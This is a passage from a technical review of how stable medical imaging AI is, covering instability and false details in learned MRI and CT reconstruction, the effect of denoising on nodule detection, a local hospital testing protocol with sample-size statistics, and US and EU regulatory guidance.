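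A shift-invariant network can still use this kind of evidence. When the whole chest moves within the image, the nodule and the fissure move together, so a filter that covers both responds the same way. But the network needs a wide enough view. *Towards automatic pulmonary nodule management in lung cancer screening with deep learning* (2016) points out that a fissure on a 2D slice looks like a blood vessel unless the image includes a large area around the nodule. A badly centred block could cut off the fissure.

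The side of the body can also matter. A mirrored chest X-ray looks like one from a person with the rare condition in which the heart lies on the right, and training on mirrored copies teaches a network to ignore that difference. The same training is harmless for moles. It is also harmless for the knees in Lemay and colleagues' test, because mirroring turns a left knee into a right knee with the same degree of arthritis.

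*Analyzing to discover origins of CNNs and ViT architectures in medical images* argues that shift invariance matters less for an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and a partly collapsed lung because these findings have a fixed location. It reports that transformers do better on them, but in its own table transformers have lower average consistency than convolutional networks on all three. Giving transformers more weight for these findings raised the AUROC of a combined model only from 0.668 to 0.670.

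The argument also wrongly equates position in the body with position in the image. The heart has a fixed place in the chest, but it moves within the image when the patient stands slightly further to one side. To use location, a developer could have the software outline the lungs, then give the classifier the finding's position relative to them. If the outline is accurate, those coordinates stay the same when the patient moves, and they still distinguish left from right.

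## When the network produces the image itself

A diagnostic network receives a finished image, and in MRI and CT another network may have helped to make it. An MRI scanner does not record pixels. It records the strengths of the waves that make up the image, a few at a time, which is why a scan takes minutes. A CT scanner records how much the body absorbs along each ray. In both cases the measurements are

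y = Ax + e,

where x is the image, A describes the physics of the scanner and e is noise. Reconstruction means working back from y to x.

To shorten an MRI scan, the operator collects fewer measurements than the image has pixels. *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction* points out that such measurements generally do not determine the image, even without noise, so the software must add assumptions about what images look like. Classical methods use a simple assumption. Total-variation minimisation, for example, looks for an image that fits the measurements with the least change in brightness between neighbouring pixels. A network learns its assumptions from example scans. Many designs first compute a crude image and then clean it with a U-Net, and some repeatedly check the result against the measurements. In the related task of denoising, the network cleans an image that is complete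 but grainy.

Suppose an MRI scan skips the wave that alternates from pixel to pixel. Adding this wave to the image changes none of the measurements, so no method can tell whether it is there. Other patterns leave a trace, but a faint one. Take two images x and x′ at distance 1 whose measurements differ by only 0.01. A method R that recovers both exactly has to turn the difference of 0.01 back into 1, so its gain is at least

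‖R(Ax) − R(Ax′)‖ / ‖Ax − Ax′‖ = 1/0.01 = 100.

If R may be wrong by 0.1 on each image, its two reconstructions still differ by at least 0.8, so the gain is at least 80. A method that returned the image halfway between x and x′ in both cases would be perfectly stable here, but wrong by 0.5 each time. If x′ is x with a small tumour added, a method that recovers both images will add or erase the tumour when noise of size 0.01 happens to point from one image's measurements towards the other's.

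### Three tests of six networks

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six published networks in three ways:

1. They searched for a tiny adversarial perturbation of the image or the measurements, aimed at the reconstruction instead of a class.
2. They added a small but clearly visible detail, such as a playing-card symbol or the words "CAN U SEE IT", and checked whether it survived. The detail stands in for something like a small tumour.
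3. They gave the network more measurements than it had trained with. Classical methods then produce a better image.

The table summarises the results. A dash marks a test whose result the main article does not describe.

| Network | Training images | Tiny perturbation | Small added detail | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | Brain MRI | Image badly deformed | Kept | Cannot use them |
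| Deep MRI | Heart MRI | Severe artefacts | Kept | Better image |
| MRI-VN | Knee MRI | Severe artefacts | Partly lost | No improvement |
| DAGAN | Brain MRI | – | Badly blurred | Worse image |
| Med 50 | Medical CT | Clear artefacts | – | Worse image |
| Ell 50 | Simulated CT of ellipses | – | Lost | Worse image |

Ell 50 was trained only on ellipses, so its failure with letters and symbols is not very surprising. The Deep MRI result is more troubling. A radiologist would reject the image that the largest perturbation produced, but the smallest perturbation, which was invisible, caused an artefact that could pass for anatomy. When Antun and colleagues added random noise a quarter as large as this perturbation, the artefact remained. The harmful perturbations therefore seem to fill a region, so ordinary noise has some chance of falling within it. That chance could be extremely small. Antun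 and colleagues did not estimate it, and they accept that large tests might show such artefacts to be infrequent.

The third test matters because some MRI scanners let the operator change the number of measurements from scan to scan. A hospital might then need a separate network for each setting.

Classical methods worked well on the perturbed data, and Antun and colleagues concluded that deep learning "typically yields unstable methods". However, they had calculated the perturbations only for the networks.

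### The same search against classical methods

Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, calculated separate perturbations for total-variation minimisation and for each of more than 25 networks. One test used knee scans from fastMRI, a public MRI dataset, with 17,178 measurements for an image of 102,400 pixels. The table gives the average error as a share of the size of the image, and perturbation sizes as shares of the size of the measurements.

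| Method | No perturbation | Worst 1% perturbation found | Worst 2.5% perturbation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 8.4% | 10.3% | 13.0% |
| U-Net applied to a crude image | 8.2% | 8.7% | 9.8% |
| Fully learned network, similar to AUTOMAP | 8.0% | 8.6% | 10.2% |
| Network that rechecks the measurements | 7.1% | 7.7% | 9.2% |

The networks were more accurate than total variation, the classical method, and lost less accuracy under attack. For every method, random noise did much less harm than noise calculated to increase the error. On simulated images of ellipses, calculated noise of 8% raised the error to 20.7% with total variation and 19.0% with the network that rechecks the measurements. With random noise of the same size, the errors were 5.5% and 2.5%.

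Genzel and colleagues added fresh random noise to the measurements throughout training, and they think this explains much of the stability. In a test on handwritten digits, a network trained without this noise broke down when the calculated perturbation reached about 15%.

Medical training data can lack this noise even though real scanners are noisy. Developers often compute the target image from a complete scan and then delete some of the measurements. The remaining measurements, including their noise, fit the target exactly, so the network never trains on a mismatch between the two. Adding noise during training is an easy remedy, but it may not be enough for every design, since AUTOMAP was trained on noisy measurements and still failed Antun and colleagues' first test.

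An average over the whole image can also hide the loss of a small detail, as Genzel and colleagues acknowledge. *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel, 2021) compares how well four methods recover such details: a U-Net, a stronger network called VarNet, a network that fits itself to each scan without training data, and a classical method that assumes the image consists of a few wavelets. On 22 knee images with real abnormalities, VarNet reproduced the abnormal areas most accurately and the classical method least accurately. But the paper also cites a knee image from the fastMRI competition in which every competing network missed a small tear of the meniscus, an injury that may need surgery.

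Darestani and colleagues tested perturbations on ten knee images and found that each method was vulnerable to those calculated for it. Perturbations calculated for the U-Net had only a mild effect on the classical method, as Antun and colleagues had found, but those calculated for the classical method also had only a mild effect on the U-Net. Darestani and colleagues decline to rank the methods by robustness, because a search may find the worst perturbation for one method and miss it for another.

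All four methods lost similar amounts of quality on scans from a different source or a different part of the body. But VarNet could not properly handle the resolution of the new knee scans until the researchers adjusted the data by hand. This weakness resembles the failures in Antun and colleagues' third test.

None of these experiments tested the effect of patient movement. In *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling*, a random circular shift changed the quality of an ordinary U-Net's MRI reconstruction by up to 4.03 decibels. With adaptive sampling added to the U-Net, the shift changed the quality by almost nothing.

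### What no method can recover

Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, generalize the calculation with the gain of 100 into a theorem. The kernel of A is the set of patterns that do not affect the measurements. A method that approximately recovers two images whose difference lies in or near the kernel lacks "kernel awareness" and must be unstable, whatever its architecture. They also prove that the harmful perturbations have a nonzero probability under reasonable models of random noise. In an experiment with Deep MRI, they drew 100 random noise patterns and kept the most harmful, then repeated this with 20 patterns and with one. The network added a false dark area to the image.

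They report that, for certain problems, adding two images to the training set is enough to make a stable network unstable. They also describe cases in which a network beats classical methods only by becoming unstable, and the larger its advantage, the less stable it is.

I don't think this contradicts the knee results of Genzel and colleagues. The theorem applies only if the network recovers two images that differ by a pattern the scanner barely records. If no two ordinary knees differ by such a pattern, a network can be accurate on all of them with a modest gain. A rare, small lesion could still be such a pattern.

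The choice of measurements affects which patterns cause problems. Genzel and colleagues repeated their knee test with measurements along parallel lines instead of lines radiating from a centre. They took more measurements this time (23% of the full set instead of 17%), but small perturbations now caused line-shaped artefacts, both with a network and with total variation.

A second line of theory concerns whether training can find a good network even when one exists. Antun and Colbrook (2021) list a paper with Hansen, *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, among the results of their work on what is and is not possible in deep learning. According to a later version of *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction (2020)*, the answer is yes under some conditions and no under others. One favourable condition is "sparsity in levels", which roughly means that a few wavelets at each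 scale are enough to describe the image. Under this condition, the researchers can construct an accurate and stable network, such as FIRENET.

According to *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems (2022)*, networks often cannot reach high accuracy when the noise is tiny, but they can be very robust relative to the noise when it is large. This fits the finding that total variation did best on noiseless ellipses and the networks did better as random noise increased.

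In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) study false details that look realistic. They consider all the realistic images that could have produced a given set of measurements. In the earlier example, if noise can reach 0.005 in any direction, a measurement halfway between Ax and Ax′ could have come from either x or x′. Any single reconstruction is then wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Their algorithms estimate the size of this ambiguity without the true image. They prove that if a method's images are always realistic and always fit the measurements, its false details cannot exceed a limit set by the scanner, the noise and the range of realistic images. But they also prove that no sufficiently stable method can avoid small false details.

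The two sides therefore agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Antun and colleagues do not rule out learned reconstruction, and Genzel and colleagues do not claim that every network is stable. Calculated perturbations also harm classical methods, and no method can reliably restore what the scanner did not record. It is still unclear how often a well-trained network produces a serious false detail under ordinary noise. Searching for the worst perturbation cannot measure that frequency, so the evidence has to come from patients' scans.

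### Reconstruction and denoising in recent clinical studies

Iagaru and colleagues cite a study that tested Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial product that reconstructs MRI scans with a network, on accelerated brain scans. Image quality was at least as good as with the standard scan in 95.7% of sequences, but 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts, often in the brainstem and the deep grey matter. In two patients, false bright or dark areas in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, but other images from the same examinations showed that there was no lesion. The study compared a fast scan plus the network with a slower standard scan, so some of the artefacts may come from the measurements that the fast scan skips and not from the network.

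The review *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* describes how too much smoothing can imitate the smudged look of a tumour inside the prostate or erase a subtle finding next to the capsule around the gland. The risk of false details grows as the scan gets faster. The review recommends similar caution with conventional ways of speeding up a scan.

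In *Evaluating the impact of deep learning‐based image denoising on low‐dose CT*, Chen, Liu and Yang (2026) measured how denoising CT scans affects a commercial nodule detector. They simulated chest scans at a tenth of the usual dose, denoised them with seven published research networks, and ran the detector on every version. The scans contained 26 solid nodules and 15 subsolid ones, which are wholly or partly hazy. The table shows how far the detector's measurements differed from those on the full-dose scans. The ranges cover the seven denoisers.

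| Measurement | Solid, low dose | Solid, denoised | Subsolid, low dose | Subsolid, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter | 2.1% | 1.4–1.5% | 15.4% | 7.5–15.9% |
| Volume | 6.0% | 4.4–4.7% | 40.2% | 17.5–29.3% |
| Average CT density | 24.4% | 8.5–15.3% | 10.7% | 6.1–8.3% |

Denoising also brought the risk categories of the solid nodules closer to those at full dose. For subsolid nodules, none of the seven networks improved the categories, even though most of the measurements had improved. Contrast probably explains much of the difference. At low dose, the contrast between nodule and lung averaged 6.65 times the noise for solid nodules and 2.47 times for subsolid ones.

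Detection of subsolid nodules also depended on the denoiser. The detector missed one nodule at full dose but found it after five of the seven denoisers, and it found another after only one denoiser. It found four others at full dose but missed them in most of the low-dose and denoised versions. The study included few such nodules, and the full-dose result is the detector's own output, not a confirmed diagnosis, so the study is better evidence about the detector's stability than about its accuracy.

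### When the scanner's software changes

Write R for the reconstruction software and f for the diagnostic model. The patient's score is f(R(y)). If the hospital installs new software R′, the score becomes f(R′(y)), although the patient, the dose and the measurements are the same. The model's input has changed by

R′(y) − R(y),

which can include different noise texture, softer edges and added or missing details. A developer who tested f with the old software has not tested it on these images.

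The model may perform worse on the new images even if they look better to a radiologist, as happened when Ahmadyar and colleagues tested a low-dose network on full-dose scans. The noise left by a denoiser is also usually correlated between neighbouring pixels, and training on independent noise may give little protection against it.

A diagnosis can be unstable even when the reconstruction is stable. Genzel and colleagues connected several reconstruction methods to a network that recognises handwritten digits, then searched for changes to the measurements that would cause a wrong answer. The reconstructed 9 in their example remained easy to read, but the network misclassified it. This happened with both total variation and learned reconstruction, so the weakness was in the classifier.

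Measurements near a limit are vulnerable even without such a search. Guidelines recommend follow-up for hazy nodules of at least 6 mm. Chen and colleagues found an average diameter error of about 1 mm for subsolid nodules at low dose, enough to take a nodule that measures 6.5 mm at full dose below the limit. With the best of the seven denoisers, the average error is about 0.5 mm, which would leave the nodule almost exactly at 6 mm, but with the worst it is still about 1 mm. The choice of denoiser could therefore determine whether the patient has a follow-up scan.

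## What to test before clinical use

Most hospitals buy diagnostic software as a closed product. Staff send it an image and get back a score, a mark or a measurement, but they cannot see the network's weights or training data. They can still measure how stable it is on images from the hospital's own patients. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025), a framework for radiology departments, starts with offline testing on local data, then moves to a limited trial and full use. No patient's care depends on the results during offline testing, so staff can submit altered images freely.

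### Questions for the vendor

The vendor's answers help staff decide which images to submit:

- At what size does the network receive the image, and how does the software crop, resize and normalise it first?
- Which altered copies (shifted, rotated, noisier or compressed) did the training include?
- Which scanners, doses, reconstruction kernels and slice thicknesses did the training and test images cover, and what were the results for each?
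- How often does the answer change between two images of the same patient, at what threshold, and how many patients did the vendor test?
- Does the same file always get the same score?
- Does the software apply a fixed limit on size, brightness or texture after the network has found something?
- Which images does the software refuse to read, and did the published accuracy count them?
- How does the vendor announce a new version, and can the hospital keep the old one until it has retested?

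A vendor that sells in the United States should have many of these answers ready. In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration asks manufacturers to describe their preprocessing, data augmentation, quality filters and choice of threshold when they apply to market a device.

### Choosing the cases and recording the results

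The hospital needs two sets of cases. About 300 consecutive recent examinations show how often answers change among ordinary patients. A second set of perhaps 100 patients with confirmed disease, or with scores close to the threshold, helps reveal problems. Staff should report the two sets separately, because answers will change much more often among hand-picked borderline cases than in the clinic.

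The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* advises hospitals to test AI on images from different manufacturers, scanner models and protocols, with a range of image quality. A hospital that uses low-dose images or images already processed by other AI software should include those too.

All the tests should use the hospital's own operating threshold. When Young and colleagues matched their melanoma model to dermatologists' sensitivity, the threshold was 20.9% on one set of images and 31.0% on another, so a vendor's default threshold may not suit local patients.

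For each submission, staff should record the score, the answer, the position and size of each finding, the software version, the scanner and the patient's group (such as age and sex). From these records they can calculate four figures for each test, overall and by scanner and patient group:

- the flip rate at the local threshold
- the median and the 95th percentile of the change in score
- the number of findings lost
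- the number of findings gained

The hospital should count new missed cases (findings lost in patients with the disease) separately from new false alarms (findings gained in healthy patients), because the two have different consequences and can cancel out in a total. If the product returns only yes or no, the hospital should ask the vendor to show the score during testing.

The hospital should also count the images that the product refuses. The FDA draft gives the example of two skin apps with the same diagnostic model, one of which discards more images as low quality. That app looks more accurate, perhaps only because it has discarded the difficult cases. Suppose the hospital submits 300 pairs of images. The product refuses one image in each of 20 pairs, and gives the two images different answers in 6 of the other 280 pairs. The flip rate is 2.1% if the pairs with refusals are excluded and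 8.7% if each refusal counts as a failure. The hospital should report both figures.

### Test 1: the same file twice

Staff submit each file twice, giving the copy new identification numbers because the product may otherwise return the score it stored for the first submission. They then open the file in the program that will create the altered images, save it without making changes, and submit it a third time. All three scores should be identical.

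If the first two scores differ, the software may use random numbers, as Monte Carlo dropout does, or the vendor may have updated it between the runs. Differences in the last decimal places can come from the hardware and hardly matter. If only the third score differs, the test has a fault. For example, the program may have compressed the image or removed information that the product needs. Staff have to correct this before the later tests, or it will look like instability there.

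### Test 2: small shifts

The shifts should match the scale of the image that the network receives. Suppose the hospital's X-rays are 2,200 × 2,200 pixels and the product shrinks every image to 512 × 512. Staff cut out a window of 2,048 × 2,048 pixels, so each input pixel covers 4 × 4 pixels of the window. Moving the window by four pixels shifts the network's input by one pixel, and moving it by two shifts the input by half a pixel. For a total stride of 32, a common value, the window has to move by up to 128 pixels, which fits within the 152 spare pixels.

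Staff should compare the shifted windows with an unshifted window of the same size, not with the full X-ray. Cropping changes the magnification once the product resizes the image, and this could change the score by itself. Staff should also exclude cases where the crop removes the finding.

Nine submissions per case are enough to test shifts. Staff submit each case once with the window in the top left corner, then eight more times with the window moved from there right, down or both ways, by the equivalent of ½, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 31 and 32 pixels of the network's input. For 300 cases, that makes 2,700 submissions, which take under eight hours at ten seconds each. Testing all 1,024 combinations of horizontal and vertical shift would take 307,200 submissions, or about five weeks.

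For about 20 cases, staff should also plot the score for every horizontal shift from 0 to 32 pixels. If the score rises and falls but returns close to its starting value at 32 pixels, the likely cause is downsampling. A score that falls steadily as the finding approaches the edge suggests border effects, dense layers or training on centred images. If half-pixel shifts change the score much more than whole-pixel shifts, resizing probably contributes. A product that first locates the lungs or the lesion and crops around them may cancel the shift. In that case, the hospital does not need to know how the network would behave without the cropping, because it has tested the whole product.

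### Test 3: doses and kernels in local use

A medical physicist can build a ladder of simulated doses, such as 100%, 50%, 25% and 10% of the usual dose. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise at full dose, cutting the dose to a fraction d raises it to σ/√d. Variances add, so the physicist has to add noise with a standard deviation of

σ · √(1/d − 1),

which is σ at half the dose, 1.7σ at a quarter and 3σ at a tenth.

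The added noise should also have the same texture as the scanner's own noise. To obtain such noise, the physicist can scan a uniform test object (a phantom) twice with the same settings and subtract one image from the other, which leaves only noise. Dividing the difference by √2 gives it the strength of the noise in a single scan, and it can then be scaled and added to patients' images. This method leaves out the extra noise behind dense parts of the body, so simulating the dose in the scanner's raw data is better where the manufacturer supports it. The ladder also needs a control image that goes through every processing step with no added noise, because the processing alone can change a network's output.

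For CT, staff should reconstruct the same scans with every kernel and slice thickness the hospital uses. Scanners often keep the raw data for only a short time, so the physicist has to arrange these reconstructions before the patients are scanned. For photographs, the equivalent tests cover progressively dimmer light, progressively stronger compression, and each model of camera or phone.

Staff should list the results by finding size. If small findings disappear at low doses while large ones remain, noise is probably hiding them. If the product still detects the nodules but their measured size or type changes with the kernel, the cause may be a fixed threshold that the software applies after the network, as in the lung-screening product that labelled solid nodules as calcified.

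### Test 4: two images from the same visit

The FDA draft distinguishes repeatability, which is tested with the same operator and device, from reproducibility, which is tested with different ones. A clinic that photographs moles can measure both on 100 patients. One nurse photographs each patient's mole twice with the same phone, putting the phone down in between, and a colleague takes a third photograph with another phone.

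A second X-ray or CT scan would expose patients to extra radiation, which can rule out a repeat study. The alternatives are phantom scans and repeat images that patients needed anyway. Phantoms lack the variety of real anatomy, and the product may reject them. Radiographers often repeat an X-ray because the first was poor, so these pairs make the product look less stable than it is.

For scores and measurements, staff should calculate the limits of agreement, which contain about 95% of the differences between the first and second images:

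mean difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences.

Suppose the differences between the scores from the same nurse's two photographs have a mean of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.042. The limits are then −0.08 and 0.09. Dividing 0.042 by √2 gives the standard deviation of repeated scores for one patient, w = 0.03. Scores often vary less near 0 and 1 than in the middle, so staff should also calculate w from patients near the threshold.

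The draft also mentions the percent coefficient of variation, which is w as a percentage of the average value. This suits volumes and diameters but can mislead for scores. A patient whose score varies by 0.01 around 0.02 has a coefficient of 50% but stays far below a threshold of 0.50, whereas a patient whose score varies by 0.03 around 0.50 has a coefficient of 6% and may get a different answer about half the time.

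If a product passes the first three tests but fails this one, the likely causes are changes in angle, lighting, focus or breathing. Better instructions for taking the pictures may help more than a different network.

### Test 5: a limited search for the worst case

The last test combines small changes, each within the range that staff saw between repeat images. For photographs, these might be a shift of up to three pixels, a rotation of up to 3°, a 5% change in brightness and slightly stronger compression. Staff create 50 random combinations, apply all 50 to each of 100 patients' images, and record the highest and lowest score the network gives each patient.

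As with worst-shift robustness, the share of patients whose answer changes depends on how many combinations staff try. If 2% of combinations change a patient's answer, the chance that at least one of 50 does so is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%.

The hospital should therefore choose the list of image changes and the number of combinations in advance. The test is most useful for identifying patients whose results are vulnerable to these changes. Young and colleagues found that when one kind of change altered the network's answer for a lesion, others often did too. A doctor should check what the ten least stable cases have in common, such as small lesions, dark skin or one particular scanner.

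The table summarises what the five tests can reveal and what the hospital can do about it.

| Result | Likely cause | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Same file gets different scores | Random numbers or an update | Ask the vendor to fix the random choices and the version |
| Score swings with shift and recovers at the total stride | Downsampling | Ask the vendor to average over shifted copies or add anti-aliasing |
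| Score falls towards the edge | Borders, dense layers or centred training images | Centre the finding when taking the image |
| Small findings disappear at low dose | Noise hides them | Set a minimum dose for using the product |
| Size or type changes with the kernel | A fixed limit after the network | Send only a kernel that has passed the test |
| Only repeat images disagree | Angle, lighting, focus or breathing | Standardise how staff take the images |
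| Only combined changes alter the answer | Scores close to the threshold, or changes that add up | Have a doctor review these patients |

### How many cases are enough

A test with no flips does not prove that flips never happen. If the true flip rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

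If the model's answer changes in none of 300 test cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of changed answers is about 1%. In a hospital that reads 20,000 examinations a year, a 1% rate would mean 200 changed answers. One change among the 300 cases raises the limit to 1.6%, and three raise it to 2.6%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases with no changes.

The limits are much wider for subgroups. If the 300 cases come equally from five scanners, each scanner has 60, and the true flip rate for a scanner could still be about 5% even if none of its 60 cases flip. If 30 of the 300 patients have the disease and the product loses none of their findings on the second image, the true rate of lost findings could still be almost 10%. This is another reason to include extra patients with confirmed disease.

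When flips do occur, the hospital should report a 95% interval. For a share p of n cases, the Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

At the veterans' hospital, 24 of 79 moles (30.4%) received inconsistent answers, with a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 41%. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either side of the estimate would require roughly 325 moles.

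Several images of the same patient are not independent cases. The 300 patients in the shift test provide 2,400 shifted images, but if one shift changes a patient's answer, others probably do too. With m images per patient and a correlation of r between their results, the number of independent comparisons they are worth is

2,400 / (1 + (m − 1) · r).

For 300 patients with m = 8 images each and a within-patient correlation of r = 0.3, the effective sample size is about 774 images. In its draft guidance, the FDA warns that ignoring the correlation makes intervals too narrow and suggests the bootstrap. The analyst draws 300 patients at random, allowing the same patient to appear more than once, and calculates the flip rate from all their images. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is the interval. If no image has flipped, the bootstrap gives a misleading interval of 0% to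 0%, so the analyst should use 3/n as the upper limit, where n is the number of patients.

Estimating the limits of agreement takes fewer cases. The standard deviation of the differences is accurate to within about 20% with 50 pairs and about 14% with 100.

### Setting limits

The American College of Radiology tells hospitals to agree on acceptable performance before testing starts. Without that agreement, hospitals may be tempted to accept whatever the product achieves. The limit can be zero flips when the same file is submitted twice, but setting limits for the other tests requires a comparison.

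Doctors also give different answers to repeat images, so their own variability is a natural benchmark. Suppose a radiologist reads 200 pairs of images, with several weeks between the first and second image of each pair so that the first is no longer fresh in memory. The radiologist changes the answer for 12 pairs (6%) and the product for 18 (9%). Three pairs appear in both groups, so only the product changes its answer for 15 pairs and only the radiologist for 9. The difference is

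(15 − 9)/200 = 3 percentage points,

and its 95% interval is

3% ± 1.96 · √(15 + 9 − (15 − 9)²/200)/200 = −1.8% to 7.8%.

If the hospital decided in advance to accept at most 5 points more than the radiologist, the product has not yet passed, because the true difference could be as large as 7.8 points. Comparing only the observed 3-point difference with the 5-point limit would ignore this uncertainty. The FDA draft makes the same point about the main result of a diagnostic study.

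Matching the radiologist's flip rate is not always enough, because a product may change its answer on an obvious tumour, while a radiologist may change theirs on pairs that any colleague would find difficult. A second doctor should therefore look at the pairs on which only the product changed its answer. When a doctor makes the final decision, the hospital can also check how often a change in the product's score alters that decision.

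The limit should be stricter when an error does more harm. Suppose 1,000 of the hospital's 20,000 patients a year have the disease. If a second image would lose the finding in 2% of them, then whether the model flags those 20 patients depends on which image is used. If a second image would add a false finding in 2% of the 19,000 healthy patients, 380 people are affected, but many of them may need only a second look from a radiologist. The hospital could reasonably accept the 380 false findings but not the 20 lost ones, which a single limit on the flip rate would not allow.

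### Patients near the threshold

The repeat images also show which patients need special handling. If repeated scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation w, and all true scores near the observed score s are about equally likely, the chance that a second image falls on the other side of the threshold t is

Φ(−|s − t| / (√2 · w)).

The √2 accounts for variation in both images. With w = 0.03, the mole that scored 0.52 has a 32% chance of scoring below 0.50 on a second photograph. For a mole at 0.60, the chance is about 1%. The chance of crossing the threshold exceeds 5% for scores within 2.33w of it, which here means between 0.43 and 0.57.

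A clinic can report this range as uncertain and ask a doctor to review every patient in it. If 6% of 20,000 patients a year have scores in this range, doctors will have 1,200 extra reviews to do. Some patients just outside the range will still get different answers, but fewer.

Taking a second image and averaging the scores also helps, because the average varies by w/√2, or 0.021. The nurse's two photographs of the mole scored 0.52 and 0.47, which average 0.495. Even with the smaller variation, this is too close to 0.50 to decide, so a dermatologist should see the mole. The clinic has to fix the number of photographs in advance, because if staff keep taking pictures until one is negative, they will clear more patients who have the disease.

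A network's own confidence is a poor substitute for this range. Young and colleagues adjusted their model's confidence using other images, but on the veterans' hospital images it still implied 90.7% accuracy when the model was right only 77.2% of the time. They also trained models that could decline to answer, but these were no better at identifying the cases they would get wrong.

### When to test again

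Christoph Wald of the American College of Radiology says that AI does not necessarily work in a hospital as it did in pre-market testing. *American College of Radiology expands tools to help practices evaluate imaging AI* (Fornell), which quotes him, lists new equipment, new protocols and different patients as changes that can affect a product's performance. The tests a hospital has to repeat depend on what has changed.

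After a product update, staff can resubmit a fixed set of about 100 stored files and compare the new scores with the old ones. Submitting 20 of them every month could also reveal an update that the vendor did not announce. Both checks should use new identification numbers, as in the first test.

Stored files come from the old system, so they cannot be used to measure the effect of a new scanner, kernel, dose setting or denoising program. After any of these changes, the hospital needs new phantom scans and a new series of patients, and should repeat the dose and kernel test and the repeat-image test. If staff start using a different camera or export images in another format, they should repeat the first test as well.

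Between tests, staff can watch the share of examinations that the product flags on each scanner. If a scanner produces 200 examinations a week and the product normally flags 10%, the expected number is 20, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 4.2.

A count below 12 or above 28 in two consecutive weeks would justify an investigation. This check misses changes that add as many flags as they remove.

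The American College of Radiology also runs a monitoring registry called Assess-AI (American College of Radiology, 2026). It compares a product's answers with labels that a language model extracts from radiologists' reports, and it lets a hospital compare its results with national figures. The registry can reveal falling agreement with radiologists, but it does not test whether the product would give the same answer for a second image of the same patient.

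### What regulators and professional bodies require

The FDA's draft guidance is the most detailed official US text on these questions. It recommends that manufacturers evaluate repeatability and reproducibility where feasible and appropriate, using phantoms, simulated images or patients. It also recommends that, depending on the risk, they test how the product responds to foreseeable changes in its input, including shifts, rotations, changes in light and random noise. According to the draft, sensitivity to these changes could be widespread in apps that use a phone's camera, such as apps for skin lesions.

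The FDA issued the draft in January 2025 and had not finalised it by October 2026. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the agency's second-priority list. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency moved it to the top-priority list for fiscal year 2027. Even the final version would contain recommendations, not binding rules. The draft addresses manufacturers and sets no maximum flip rate. It also does not generally require a plan for monitoring performance after sale for products that reach the market through the 510(k) route, which relies on equivalence to an existing device.

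The European Union's law is binding but less specific. *Article 15* of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle and to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the manufacturer measured it. The article also calls for measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. It sets no numerical limits and does not explicitly require manufacturers to publish repeatability, but the European Commission is to encourage others to develop benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect the legal terms with those of machine-learning research.

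The EU AI Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, moved the starting date for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. From then, the devices must meet the high-risk rules in addition to the EU's existing medical device law. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the amendment also clarifies a grace period for older systems, so the new rules may not cover some products that hospitals already use.

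Technical standards could eventually supply the missing detail. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers manufacturers' quality management.

Hospitals will also have duties under the Act. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to follow the instructions, provide competent human oversight, manage the input data and monitor how the system works. They must also keep logs for at least six months and report risks and incidents. A hospital that changes a kernel without checking whether the instructions cover it could have trouble meeting the duty to follow them.

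Professional standards come closest to a local test protocol. The American College of Radiology approved its practice parameter at its 2026 annual meeting. Under it, each department should set up a group that oversees its AI products, test each product on local data and decide who can switch it off. Medical physicists should assess how changes in hardware or protocols affect a product. The College describes the document as educational and not as a legal standard of care, but places responsibility and liability for patient care on the department and the doctors who use the product.

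In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024) covers similar ground, and the College's 2024 infographic of the same title advises departments to record performance at the start so that they can compare it with later results. The IAEA's *Clinical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Medical Imaging and Radiotherapy* is an international guide for medical physicists.

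These documents do not set the shifts, doses, number of repeat images or acceptable number of changed answers, so the hospital must choose them. They also leave a gap when one AI product analyzes images that another has processed. The American College of Radiology's practice parameter excludes AI that reconstructs images, although it advises testing diagnostic products on images that other AI has processed. A manufacturer cannot test its product with every combination of scanner, kernel and denoiser that its customers might use, so a hospital may be the first to test its own combination. Small departments may lack a physicist or data scientist to run the tests. The practice parameter allows them to share such staff with other hospitals, and departments with the same product and scanner settings could also pool their cases. Five departments with 60 cases each would have the 300 needed to lower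 the upper limit on the flip rate to 1% if no answers flipped.
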